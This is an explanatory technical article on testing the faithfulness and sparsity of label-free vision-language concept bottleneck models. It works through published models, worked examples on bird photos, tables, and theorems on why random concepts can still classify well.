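# How to evaluate the faithfulness and sparsity of vision-language concept bottleneck models

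## What a label-free concept bottleneck is and what there is to test

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores its input on a list of named concepts and then computes the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues coined the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested the design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying bird species. The design is appealing because a person can read the concept scores and change them. For example, if the model misclassifies a photo of a white-bellied bird and the user finds a high score for "yellow belly", they can correct that score and see whether the predicted species changes.

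Koh and colleagues trained on images that people had already labelled with concepts. Most datasets have no such labels, and collecting them is expensive. A label-free CBM instead takes its concept names from a language model and its scores from a model that handles images and text together. Koh and colleagues could compare each predicted concept with an annotator's label, and they found an average error of about 3 percent on birds. The builder of a label-free model usually has no such labels, so it takes a separate test to find out whether the "yellow belly" score has anything to do with yellow bellies.

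### One bird, from pixels to species

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) shows a photograph of a Bobolink, a North American songbird, with its model's explanation for the image. The photo first goes through the backbone, a frozen image network that turns the pixels into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, none of which has a name. Here the backbone is a ResNet-18 already trained on birds, and $d$ is 512.

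The next layer is the concept layer, a matrix $W_c$ with $k$ rows (one per concept) and $d$ columns. Multiplying it by $z$ gives $k$ concept scores, $g(z) = W_c z$. Srivastava and colleagues standardise each score against the training images, so a score of zero is the training average and a negative score is below it.

The final layer is a second matrix, $W_F$, with one row for each of the $C$ classes (200 species here) and one column per concept. The class scores are $W_F\,g(z) + b_F$, where $b_F$ is a constant for each class, and the highest class score wins. The contribution of concept $i$ to class $j$ is the concept's score times its weight for that class, $g_i(z)\cdot(W_F)_{ji}$. For the Bobolink photo, the contributions to the class "Bobolink" run as follows:

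- black v on the back: 4.30
- black and white striped head: 1.94
- black head and back: 0.27
- small round body: 0.07
- NOT white stripes above the eyes: 0.01
- all other concepts together: 0.03

The contributions add up to 6.62, and about two thirds of that comes from a single concept. "NOT" marks a negative score. The photo scored below average on white eye stripes, and the Bobolink row has a negative weight for that concept, so their product is a small positive contribution.

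Because the final layer is linear, the $k$ contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score. Models differ in how many of those contributions are non-zero. A final layer is dense if nearly all of its weights are non-zero, so that each class depends on nearly every concept, and sparse if only a few are. Model builders usually make the layer sparse by adding a training penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero.

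### Where the names and scores come from

Most label-free models rely on CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021). CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million image–text pairs to produce similar vectors for a picture and its own text and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs. The similarity between a photo's vector and the vector for "yellow belly" then serves as a rough score for how well the phrase fits the photo. The other common source of concept labels is Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a photo and a free-text phrase and returns boxes where the phrase might apply, each with a confidence score. A concept label from either model, used in place of a human annotator's, is a surrogate label.

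*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces LF-CBM. They prompt GPT-3 for each class's identifying features, the things commonly seen around it and its superclasses, then filter out names that are long, redundant, too close to a class name or barely detectable by CLIP. They train the concept layer's weights $W_c$ so that each concept's scores across the training images track CLIP's similarities between those images and the concept's name, and they drop concepts where the match stays weak. The final layer is sparse, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

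*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, which starts from 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, cut into short phrases. A selection algorithm keeps phrases that separate the classes and cover different aspects of each one. The rows of $W_c$ are CLIP's text vectors for these phrases, so LaBo learns no concept layer. Each concept's score is the dot product of its row with CLIP's image vector. The final layer is dense because its weights pass through a softmax, which makes them all positive.

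*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, which later papers call LM4CV, for classifying images with very few concepts. It learns a small set of vectors that separate the classes, replaces each with the nearest GPT-3 phrase in CLIP's text space, and fits a dense linear layer on CLIP's scores for those phrases. It used as few as 32 phrases for 200 bird species.

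*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) converts a trained network into a CBM. Each row of $W_c$ is either the direction that separates example images with a concept from those without it or, in the label-free version, CLIP's text vector for a concept name from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday relations between things. The final layer is sparse. A variant called PCBM-h adds a second linear map from $z$ to the classes, which bypasses the concepts.

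VLG-CBM, the source of the Bobolink example, still takes its concept names from a language model, but it labels the training photos with the object detector Grounding DINO instead of CLIP's similarities. Srivastava and colleagues prompt the detector with the concepts listed for each photo's class, mark a concept present if some box clears a confidence threshold, and train $W_c$ on these yes/no labels. When they checked the detector against CUB's human labels, it found about 97 percent of the concepts that were present, but only about 72 percent of its "present" labels were right. The final layer is sparse, averaging as few as five non-zero weights per class in the main experiments.

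Two models find concepts first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of them, DN-CBM. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild CLIP's image vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a concept, named after the closest of 20,000 common English words in CLIP's text space. The final layer is also sparse, and the chosen penalty determines how sparse.

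*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents M-CBM, which runs the same kind of autoencoder on any backbone. GPT-4.1 names each dictionary entry from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as only a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images per concept, then train a new $W_c$ on the labels and a sparse final layer.

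The evaluations repeatedly use five image datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain general objects, Places365 contains scenes, and CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) contains 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. The table gives the set-up of Oikarinen and colleagues. The ceiling in the fifth column is the accuracy of the same backbone with no bottleneck. It usually comes from a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on $z$.

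| Dataset | Classes ($C$) | Backbone ($d$) | LF-CBM concepts ($k$) | Accuracy without bottleneck | LF-CBM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CLIP ResNet-50 (1,024) | 128 | 88.80% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CLIP ResNet-50 (1,024) | 824 | 70.10% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 200 | ResNet-18 (512) | 211 | 76.70% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 365 | ResNet-50 (2,048) | 2,202 | 48.56% | 43.68% |
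| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 (2,048) | 4,505 | 76.13% | 71.95% |

Testers focus most on CUB because annotators marked 312 attributes on its photos. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy, kept 112 of the attributes, and smoothed them by majority vote within each species, so the labels in that version describe the species. For example, if more than half the crows had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. A dull brown female Bobolink gets the labels that fit most Bobolink photos, and a model that scores her correctly will be marked wrong wherever she differs from those labels.

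### Information leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the class that the concept's name does not account for. Suppose two species have equally yellow bellies, but the "yellow belly" score tends to be higher for one of them. The final layer can use that difference to tell them apart, and the explanation will attribute the prediction to belly color. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with celebrity photos, where a score named "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team because the team helps to predict the class "male".

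*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) states a strict version of the requirement. Once we know whether the concept is present, the score should tell us nothing more about the image. In symbols, $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$, where $Z_j$ is the score, $X$ the image, $C_j$ the true concept, and $I$ (mutual information) measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Very few scores would pass. A score that rises with the brightness of the yellow fails, though this is mostly harmless. The extra information does harm when it concerns the class and the final layer puts weight on it.

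Leakage can also enter through the labels. De Santis and colleagues point to the step in VLG-CBM where the detector receives only the concepts listed for the photo's own class. If "black v on the back" appears only on the Bobolink's list, only Bobolink photos can get a positive label for it. The row of $W_c$ trained on those labels learns something very close to the class label "Bobolink". That would also explain why one concept could supply 4.30 of a total of 6.62.

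### Three claims that share the word "faithful"

Papers call a CBM faithful when they mean quite different things, and a tester has to decide which one is at issue.

Concept faithfulness is how well the score under a concept's name tracks whether that concept is in the image. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept layer as faithful if its scores are as close as possible to the true concept values, on average over images from the actual task. Decision faithfulness is how well the concepts shown to the user account for the model's output. An explanation is plausible if it seems sensible to people, and Rao and colleagues warn that explanations from CBMs may be plausible without being faithful.

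The Bobolink list does very well on decision faithfulness. The five displayed concepts make up 6.59 of the 6.62, which is nearly everything that went into the class score. Its concept faithfulness is less clear. "Black and white striped head" and "black head and back" both have positive scores, and it's hard to see how one head could be both. A positive score may only mean "more than the average bird", or one of the concepts may track something other than what its name describes, and the explanation gives no way to tell which.

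Suppose instead that every score were right but the final layer were dense over a few hundred concepts. The user would read five true statements about the bird, while the remaining concepts, each contributing a little, supplied most of the total. In PCBM-h, too, accurate concepts may not matter enough to the prediction. It reaches 68 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 52 percent for the plain post-hoc CBM, and the gain comes through a path that bypasses the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that this path takes effect where the concept-based prediction is wrong, so no list of concepts explains the answer for those images.

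Plausibility can fail while the other two hold. Srivastava and colleagues counted how often absent concepts, such as "NOT yellowish-brown wings", appear among the top five reasons for a prediction on CUB. Such concepts appeared 23 percent of the time for LF-CBM and 0.56 percent of the time for VLG-CBM. A reason like this may be true of the bird and may have decided the class, but a birdwatcher will still find it irrelevant.

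Plausibility can also hold when both of the others fail, which is more worrying. GPT-3 wrote its phrases when asked for the features that distinguish each species, so whenever the predicted species is right, phrases from that species' list will tend to suit the bird. People who approve of them are confirming that GPT-3 described Bobolinks accurately, and they would approve just the same if $W_c$ had learned something else entirely.

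### Why class accuracy tests none of the three

Most of these papers report accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly, as their main result. Accuracy doesn't depend on whether the concept names match what the scores measure. If the names are shuffled among a finished model's $k$ scores, every prediction stays the same, but the explanations become wrong and concept faithfulness is lost. Accuracy also doesn't depend on how many concepts contribute to a class score. A score of 6.62 has the same effect on the prediction whether it comes from five concepts or two hundred, which is why some newer papers report accuracy at a fixed number of concepts per decision (the metrics NEC and NCC).

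Accuracy measures how much of the class information in $z$ remains after multiplying by $W_c$. The final layer is trained after the concept layer and fits its weights to whatever scores it receives, so scores that don't match their named concepts can still be useful for classification. Even a random $W_c$ gives good accuracy if it has enough rows.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a model can classify accurately even when its concept scores don't match their names. They use Elements, a synthetic dataset of drawn objects, such as a red striped square, whose true shape, colour and texture are known. They classify the concept scores with both the usual trained final layer and an oracle, a fixed rule that correctly maps true concepts to the 36 classes. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the oracle should work on them too. VLG-CBM gets 100 percent of the classes right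 with its trained layer but 4 percent with the oracle, where guessing would give about 3 percent. LF-CBM with CLIP labels falls from 99 percent to 54 percent.

Elements is a hard case for these models because its coloured shapes on a white background are far from the natural images that Grounding DINO was trained on, so the 4 percent is not an estimate for bird photos. But Debole and colleagues found a milder version of the same result on three datasets with reference concept labels. They gave LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM the reference vocabulary, so bad concept names can't explain the result. The models still often predicted the right class from poor concepts, and accuracy was not strongly correlated with concept quality.

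## Why a dense final layer makes explanations uninformative

The Bobolink explanation ended with a line combining all the other concepts, which contributed only 0.03 out of 6.62, so a reader can safely skip it. When the final layer is dense, that line can account for almost the whole class score.

Most label-free papers build their explanations the same way. Compute each concept's contribution $u_i$ to the predicted class, sort the contributions by size, print the top five with their names, and add everything else into one last entry, usually called "sum of other concepts". A tester can then compute the share of the total that the five hold:

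$$S_5 = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top five}} |u_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |u_i|}$$

This calculation takes a minute for anyone who has the scores and weights. Someone with only a published figure has to use the printed remainder in the denominator. Positive and negative contributions may have cancelled inside that remainder, so the result is an upper limit on the true share.

### What the five named concepts are worth

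Srivastava and colleagues print explanations of the same photos from several models, so the shares are easy to calculate by hand. These are the figures for a photo of a small blue bird. The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class.

| Model | Top five, added up | Sum of other concepts | Share held by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.10 | 41.25 | 0.2% |
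| LF-CBM | 7.10 | 4.22 | 63% |
| VLG-CBM at NEC 5 | 9.72 | 0.00 | 100% |

LaBo's top five concepts include "colors are very vibrant and beautiful" and "one of the most beautiful north american songbirds", and each contributes only 0.02 because the score is spread across thousands of concepts. LaBo keeps 50 concepts per class by default, or 10,000 for 200 bird species, and its softmax gives every concept a positive weight for every species. The average contribution is about 0.004, so the top five are each roughly five times the average but together make up only a fifth of one percent of the total.

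Elsewhere in the same paper, Srivastava and colleagues say that LaBo's top five concepts usually account for less than 0.01 percent of the total. That can't be right for a 10,000-concept bird model, because the five largest of 10,000 positive numbers must make up at least 0.05 percent of their sum, so the printed example is more reliable.

LF-CBM's final layer is sparse by its designers' standard, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, yet more than a third of this bird's score comes from concepts outside the five shown to the reader. For the other two birds in the same comparison, the top five concepts account for 58 and 50 percent of the score. Oikarinen and colleagues report a similar share for their sparse models, 60 to 70 percent, but only "a few percentage" for a dense version of LF-CBM.

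The dense and sparse versions often list much the same five concepts, so readers can't detect the problem from the names alone. Crowd workers who saw only the names had little preference between the versions.

Their dense ImageNet model shows how a dense final layer makes errors hard to debug. It labels a toy poodle "miniature poodle" with 96 percent confidence and a class score of about 25. The ten largest contributors include "long, curly hair" and "a poodle", but also "a ram", "a marshmallow" and "a person in a lab coat". Nearly all of the score comes from 4,512 other features, which the explanation combines into a single entry. The features that made the model choose miniature over toy are probably among them.

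### Contributions that cancel

LM4CV has far fewer concepts than LaBo, and its explanations go wrong in a different way. For one of the three birds, which has a yellow head, LM4CV's top five concepts are three kinds of orange bill, "yellow and black plumage" and "bright blue and orange plumage". Their contributions range from 141.48 down to 76.97 and add up to 499.09. The other concepts contribute −257.02, so the total is 242.07.

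Dividing 499.09 by 242.07 gives a meaningless share of 206 percent, so the formula for $S_5$ uses absolute values. De Santis and colleagues also take absolute contributions when they measure how many concepts a decision needs. With absolute values, the top five concepts account for at most 66 percent. Their share may be much lower, because the remaining contributions, which sum to −257, could be a few modest negatives or could be positives totaling 1,000 and negatives totaling −1,257.

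A smaller case lets us see all the terms. Srivastava and colleagues also cut LM4CV down to five concepts in total. For the small blue bird it gives these contributions, with the concept names shortened:

- reddish brown head and neck: 382.61
- plumage in yellow, green and blue: 95.61
- yellow underside with black bars: 51.36
- a broad tail, short for a pelican: −36.48
- mottled brown upper back: −243.90

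The influences add up to a net of 249.20, but their absolute values add up to 809.96. The first concept's influence is 154 percent of the net and 47 percent of the absolute total. The second-largest influence counts against the predicted class, so a figure that showed only supporting concepts would omit it. No influence is grouped into a remainder here, but the explanation is still useless because it attributes a reddish brown head to a blue bird.

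The final layer needs large weights to magnify the tiny differences in CLIP's similarity scores that decide a class. Yan and colleagues note that these scores are all positive, and they could correct wrong predictions by changing a single score by 0.03. Suppose a photo scores 0.27 on one concept and 0.25 on another, with weights of +400 and −400. The contributions are 108 and −100, which together add only 8 to the class score.

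The zero point of the scores matters as well, and it is easy to overlook. For any concept with score $s$, weight $w$ and training average $m$,

$$w\,s = w\,(s - m) + w\,m$$

The last term is the same for every photo, so it can move into the class's constant $b_F$ without changing any prediction. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM already do this by standardising their scores. LM4CV and LaBo use raw CLIP scores, so their contributions include a large fixed part that doesn't depend on the photo. LaBo's remainders for the three birds are 41.25, 41.69 and 42.29, which look very much like a background amount that any bird would get.

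A tester comparing shares across models should therefore standardise every model's scores before taking absolute values. That would probably raise LaBo's 0.2 percent, though it is unlikely to rise much with 10,000 weights involved. It would also shrink some of LM4CV's huge opposing terms. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the negative terms come from irrelevant concepts, which a dense layer has no pressure to drop. That may well be one cause, but the raw scores must be another, because a negative weight on an always-positive score always produces a negative contribution.

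### Pruning to the top five

If the five named concepts explain a decision, the model should reach the same decision with the others removed. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB. They kept the five largest-magnitude weights in each row of the final layer $W_F$, set the rest to zero, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Final layer before pruning | Predictions that changed |
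|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | trained to NEC 5 | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | no NEC limit | 49.21% |
| LaBo | no NEC limit | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | no NEC limit | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM scores close to zero because it already had about five non-zero weights per class, which left almost nothing to prune. Its score is 0.12 percent, or about seven photos in CUB's test set, rather than exactly zero because NEC is an average. Most classes have around five weights, but a few have more and lose some. LF-CBM trained to NEC 5 would also score close to zero. The row confirms that the NEC limit works, but the comparison doesn't show whether VLG-CBM's concepts are better.

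The LF-CBM row is the most informative because the model's sparsity was chosen so that people could interpret it, yet half of its predictions on birds depend on concepts outside the five largest weights.

I would read the figures for LaBo and LM4CV more loosely.

When a model uses raw scores, pruning a concept also removes its fixed part $w\,m$, which the unpruned model had balanced against its other terms. Some of the changed predictions therefore come from removing these constants rather than from losing evidence. LM4CV's 98.34 percent is close to the 99.5 percent expected from picking one of 200 species at random. A gentler test would replace each pruned concept with its average contribution instead of zero.

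The test also prunes concepts by their weights for a whole class, while an explanation ranks their contributions for one photo. A concept with a middling weight and a very high score can therefore top the list for a photo and still be pruned. One can test the explanation itself by keeping the five concepts it lists for that photo, setting all other concept scores to their averages when scoring every class, and checking whether the model still predicts the same class.

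### Reasons that rest on absent concepts

LF-CBM's explanation for the small blue bird lists "iridescent feathers" and four features the bird lacks: "NOT a brown and white color scheme", "NOT white and black coloration", "NOT a black bib with white stripes" and "NOT a black and white color scheme".

"NOT" marks a below-average score in the explanation of a single photo, as with the Bobolink's eye stripes, but a negative weight in a diagram of a class's weights, so the two are easy to confuse. A below-average score on a concept with a positive weight counts against the class.

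On CUB, "NOT" reasons make up 23.10 percent of LF-CBM's top-five entries, or more than one per photo, and 0.56 percent of VLG-CBM's, or about one in every 36 photos. Srivastava and colleagues treat these reasons as less informative. Oikarinen and colleagues present one as a strength, because their model recognises a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head" and the lack of "a rosy breast" adds to its confidence.

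The absence of a feature can be useful evidence. If two species differ only in that one lacks a wing bar, a birdwatcher would point to the missing bar. But absence usually rules out far fewer species than presence does. If 10 of 200 species have a feature, seeing it leaves 10 candidates and not seeing it leaves 190. The blue bird's list is also repetitive, because three of its four "NOT" reasons are nearly the same point about brown, black and white. From all three, a reader learns little more than that the bird is not black and white.

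Standardising concept scores should keep the absence of a rare concept from contributing much to an explanation. If a concept is either present or absent and 2 percent of photos have it, a photo with the concept scores +7 after standardising and a photo without it scores about −0.14, so its absence contributes little. If 80 percent of photos have it, a photo without it scores −2, and its absence is unusual enough to deserve a larger contribution. However, concept scores trained to follow CLIP's similarities are not yes/no values, and a below-average score may reflect a slightly different shade or pose. A large "NOT" contribution for a rare feature is therefore a reason to check the score.

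Sparsity doesn't remove the reliance on "NOT" reasons. With LF-CBM limited to NEC 5, five reasons account for the blue bird's entire score, but four of them are still "NOT" reasons, and those four contribute 94 percent of it.

VLG-CBM's low count of "NOT" reasons may also be due partly to its class-restricted labels, not just to good concepts. These labels can turn a concept score into a class detector, which can identify a class without relying on absent concepts. De Santis and colleagues removed the restriction and labelled every concept on every photo. In their printed example, a great grey shrike, four of the five reasons are "NOT" reasons, including "NOT large black spider". This is only one photo, but anyone citing the 0.56 percent should repeat the count on the unrestricted version.

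### What speaks for a dense layer

The main argument for a dense layer is accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues trained LF-CBM both ways:

| Dataset | Sparse | Dense | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 87.50% | +1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 67.93% | +2.80 |
| CUB | 74.31% | 74.25% | −0.06 |
| Places365 | 43.68% | 48.25% | +4.57 |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 74.09% | +2.14 |

The dense layer is more accurate than the sparse one on four datasets but not on CUB, where it starts to overfit. It is less clear that the gain comes from evidence the sparse layer had to ignore. On Places365, the dense model comes within a third of a percentage point of the same backbone with no bottleneck. It has 2,202 concepts, more than the 2,048 numbers in the backbone vector, so a dense layer over the concept scores can rebuild the ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called.

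Yang and colleagues found that LaBo also gains accuracy from more concepts, but the returns shrink quickly when training data are plentiful. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy rises from 83.83 percent with five concepts per class to 85.71 percent with 50. With a single training image per class, it rises from 52.54 to 63.03 percent, so a large set of concepts helps most when labelled images are scarce.

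A second argument for a dense layer is that a sparse one leaves out concepts that matter. De Santis and colleagues point out that ImageNet's pineapple class includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field, and it is hard to cover both with five concepts. This is a good argument for letting a class draw on many concepts, but a weaker one for using thousands of them on one photo, since a peeled pineapple doesn't need the concepts for the field.

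A sparse layer's explanation is complete for that layer, but it doesn't explain the dense layer's predictions, because the two are different models. For the yellow-headed bird, LF-CBM's original layer gives "a yellow head" 1.96 and also lists "a bright orange breast". At NEC 5, "a yellow head" rises to 2.36 and the breast is no longer listed.

A dense layer is still linear, so it can answer some questions exactly. Each weight gives the change in the class score per unit change in one concept's score. A reader can also sum contributions by group, such as all concepts about the bill or about wing colour, which reduces thousands of tiny terms to a dozen readable ones. To see why the model chose toy poodle over miniature poodle, a reader can compute each concept's contribution to the difference between the two class scores, $g_i(z)\cdot\left((W_F)_{ji} - (W_F)_{li}\right)$ for predicted class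 $j$ and rival $l$. Concepts that support both classes equally cancel, and the top-five share of what remains shows whether a handful of concepts decided between them.

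## Why meaningless concepts can classify well

On Places365, a dense final layer could reproduce the backbone's linear classifier even if the concept layer were untrained. Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They fill $W_c$ with random numbers, so that no row represents a concept, and derive how closely a final layer on top could copy a classifier trained directly on $z$. Yan and colleagues had already found that randomly chosen concepts catch up with carefully chosen ones as their number grows, and the theorem explains much of this.

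### The theorem and its proof

Start with a linear classifier on the backbone's output. Its score for one class is $f(z) = w^\top z + b$, where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights. The copy has to work from the $k$ concept scores, so it has the form $\tilde f(z) = \tilde w^\top W_c z + \tilde b$. Each entry of $W_c$ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. For a given $W_c$, choose the $\tilde w$ and $\tilde b$ that make the squared difference between the two class scores as small as possible, on average over images. Averaging that smallest error over all random draws of $W_c$ gives $E(k)$, and Theorem 4.1 of the VLG-CBM paper bounds it:

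$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad (k<d), \qquad E(k)=0 \quad (k\ge d)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the backbone's outputs. It equals the variance of those outputs along the direction in which they vary most. $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. The bound decreases linearly with the number of random concepts $k$ and reaches zero when $k$ equals the dimension of the backbone's output.

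The proof is mostly geometric. The copy's effective weights on $z$ are $W_c^\top\tilde w$, a weighted sum of the $k$ random rows of $W_c$. The task is to choose $\tilde w$ so that this sum is as close as possible to $w$.

The constant $\tilde b$ can absorb any average difference between the two class scores, which leaves only the variance of the difference:

$$(w - W_c^\top\tilde w)^\top\,\Sigma\,(w - W_c^\top\tilde w) \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\,\lVert w - W_c^\top\tilde w\rVert^2$$

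Minimising the right-hand side is an ordinary least-squares problem. The linear combinations of the rows form a $k$-dimensional subspace. The best choice is the orthogonal projection of $w$ onto that subspace, and the error is the squared distance between $w$ and its projection.

The squared length of the drop from $w$ to the subspace is $(1-k/d)\lVert w\rVert^2$ on average. The normal distribution favours no direction, so the subspace is equally likely to point anywhere, and turning it at random while $w$ stays put is equivalent to fixing it and turning $w$ at random. So let the subspace be the span of the first $k$ coordinate axes, and let $v$ be $w$ after a random rotation. The rows can match the first $k$ coordinates of $v$ exactly but cannot match any of the other $d-k$, so the squared length of the drop is the sum of the squares of those $d-k$ coordinates. A random rotation keeps the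 length of $w$ and treats all coordinates alike, so each coordinate has an average square of $\lVert w\rVert^2/d$, and multiplying by $d-k$ gives the result. For example, with $d=3$ and $k=2$, the subspace is a random plane through the origin, and on average a third of the squared length of $w$ lies outside it.

Once $k$ reaches $d$, the rows span the whole space (with probability 1), so no part of $w$ lies outside their span. The exact copy has weights $\tilde w = (W_c^{+})^\top w$, where $W_c^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which satisfies $W_c^{+}W_c z = z$. The same construction works for all the classes, because they share $W_c$ and each has its own final-layer weights.

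### Real sizes

Putting the sizes of the published LF-CBM models into the formula shows how much room a random layer of the same shape would leave.

| Dataset | Concepts ($k$) | Backbone numbers ($d$) | Factor $1-k/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 1,024 | 0.20 |
| CUB | 211 | 512 | 0.59 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 2,048 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | 0 |

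On ImageNet and Places365, a dense final layer over random concepts could perfectly match any linear classifier on the backbone. LF-CBM's accuracy with a dense layer on those two datasets therefore gives no evidence about its concepts.

The 0.59 for CUB is harder to interpret. If the backbone's outputs varied equally in every direction, the bound would be exact, and 211 random concepts would miss 59 percent of the variance in each class score. Real outputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make the bound far too pessimistic. Suppose the largest variance is 20 times the average and $w$ points in a typical direction. The bound is then nearly 12 times the variance of the class score, while always predicting the average score would give an error equal to that variance. The 0.59 therefore leaves open how well 211 random concepts do on birds.

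Squared error also differs from accuracy. A prediction depends only on which class scores highest, so if the top two classes score 9 and 4, errors below 2.5 in each score can't swap their order. A real final layer trains on the class labels rather than on the outputs of the classifier on $z$, so it may learn a better classifier within the same subspace.

### What the theorem assumes

Both layers have to be linear. Standardising the scores does no harm, because the final layer's weights and constants can undo it.

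Randomness matters only for the bound for $k < d$. The exact copy requires only that $W_c$ have $d$ independent rows, and a trained concept layer can meet that condition as well as a random one. A trained layer may not meet it if many of its rows are near-duplicates ("a yellow belly", "yellow underparts"), so checking the singular values of the actual $W_c$ is more reliable than just comparing $k$ with $d$.

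The most important assumption is that the final layer is dense and free to take any weights. LaBo's rule that all weights are positive restricts the layer less than it seems to, since adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. Sparsity is a real restriction because, with five non-zero weights per class, the copy can add up only five rows. If those five were picked without regard to $w$, the proof would apply with $k=5$, and on a 512-dimensional backbone the copy would recover about 1 percent of the squared length of $w$. Training can pick more useful rows. A rough calculation for 512 random rows gives about 8 percent for the five closest to $w$.

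The theorem doesn't cover this selection step, and the rough calculation is a poor guide. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, 512 random concepts at NEC 5 still gave 68.9 percent accuracy on CUB, against 76.7 percent for the backbone with no bottleneck. Recovering 8 percent of a weight vector should give much lower accuracy. The calculation treats all directions in the backbone's output as equally important, but the CUB backbone had already trained on those 200 species.

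### When far fewer concepts are enough

Schmalwasser and colleagues consider the case of uneven outputs. They start from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that a network's outputs lie on or near a surface whose dimension, $m$, is far smaller than that of the space around it. A backbone may produce 2,048 numbers per photo, but if the photos differ in only about 50 independent ways, the outputs occupy roughly a 50-dimensional surface.

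The tool they bring in is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In its usual form, it states that a random projection of a finite set of points into $k$ dimensions keeps all the distances between them nearly unchanged, provided $k$ is large enough, and that the required $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Baraniuk and Wakin extended the lemma in 2009 from finite sets to whole surfaces. In their version, random projection keeps every distance on the surface within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$, with probability $1-p$, if

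$$k = O\!\left(\frac{m\,\log(d\,V R\,\tau^{-1}\epsilon^{-1})\,\log(1/p)}{\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

where $V$ is the surface's volume, $1/\tau$ limits how sharply it curves, and $R$ describes how regularly points can cover it. The required $k$ is proportional to $m$ and rises only with the logarithm of $d$. If distances survive, two different backbone outputs always get different lists of concept scores, so the scores determine the output.

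This is a statement about scaling and shouldn't be used to calculate how many concepts are needed. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the $1/\epsilon^2$ factor alone is 100, so a surface of just 21 dimensions would call for more than 2,048 concepts, before counting the logarithms and the hidden constant. The result also may not apply to most label-free CBMs, because their final layer is linear, and recovering the output from the scores on a curved surface may take a non-linear classifier.

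So Schmalwasser and colleagues also work out a simpler case that gives an exact recipe. They make three assumptions:

- The outputs lie on a flat $m$-dimensional subspace, so $z = Uu$, where the $m$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $u$ is a list of $m$ numbers.
- The original classifier on the backbone is linear up to a softmax, with weights $W_g$.
- The concept scores are $s = \sigma(W_c z)$, where $W_c$ is random with $k \ge m$ rows and $\sigma$ is some invertible function applied to each score, such as tanh.

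Undoing $\sigma$ gives $\sigma^{-1}(s) = W_c U u$. The matrix $W_cU$ has $k$ rows and only $m$ columns, and because $W_c$ is random its columns are independent with probability 1. Its pseudoinverse therefore recovers $u$, and multiplying by $U$ recovers the whole backbone output:

$$z = U\,(W_cU)^{+}\,\sigma^{-1}(s)$$

Applying $W_g$ to this $z$ gives exactly the original prediction. For example, suppose $d=3$, $m=1$, and every output is a multiple of $(1, 2, 2)$. The only concept is the random row $(0.5, -1, 2)$, with no $\sigma$. The output $(1, 2, 2)$ has a score of 2.5, and $(2, 4, 4)$ has a score of 5. Dividing the score by 2.5 and multiplying by $(1, 2, 2)$ recovers all three numbers from one meaningless score.

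Real outputs lie near a subspace rather than exactly on it, so $k=m$ concepts are too few. A random square matrix usually shrinks some directions almost to nothing, so inverting it greatly amplifies whatever lies outside the subspace. Adding concepts beyond $m$ quickly fixes this. With four times as many concepts as dimensions, the matrix stretches no direction more than about three times as much as any other.

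The CUB backbone may be an example. Training a network to tell classes apart tends to pull each class's outputs towards that class's average, and CUB's 200 class averages span at most 199 dimensions around their centre. LF-CBM has 211 concepts on CUB, so if the backbone's outputs lie close to those averages, a random layer of that size could keep most of what the final layer needs, even though the factor in the theorem is 0.59.

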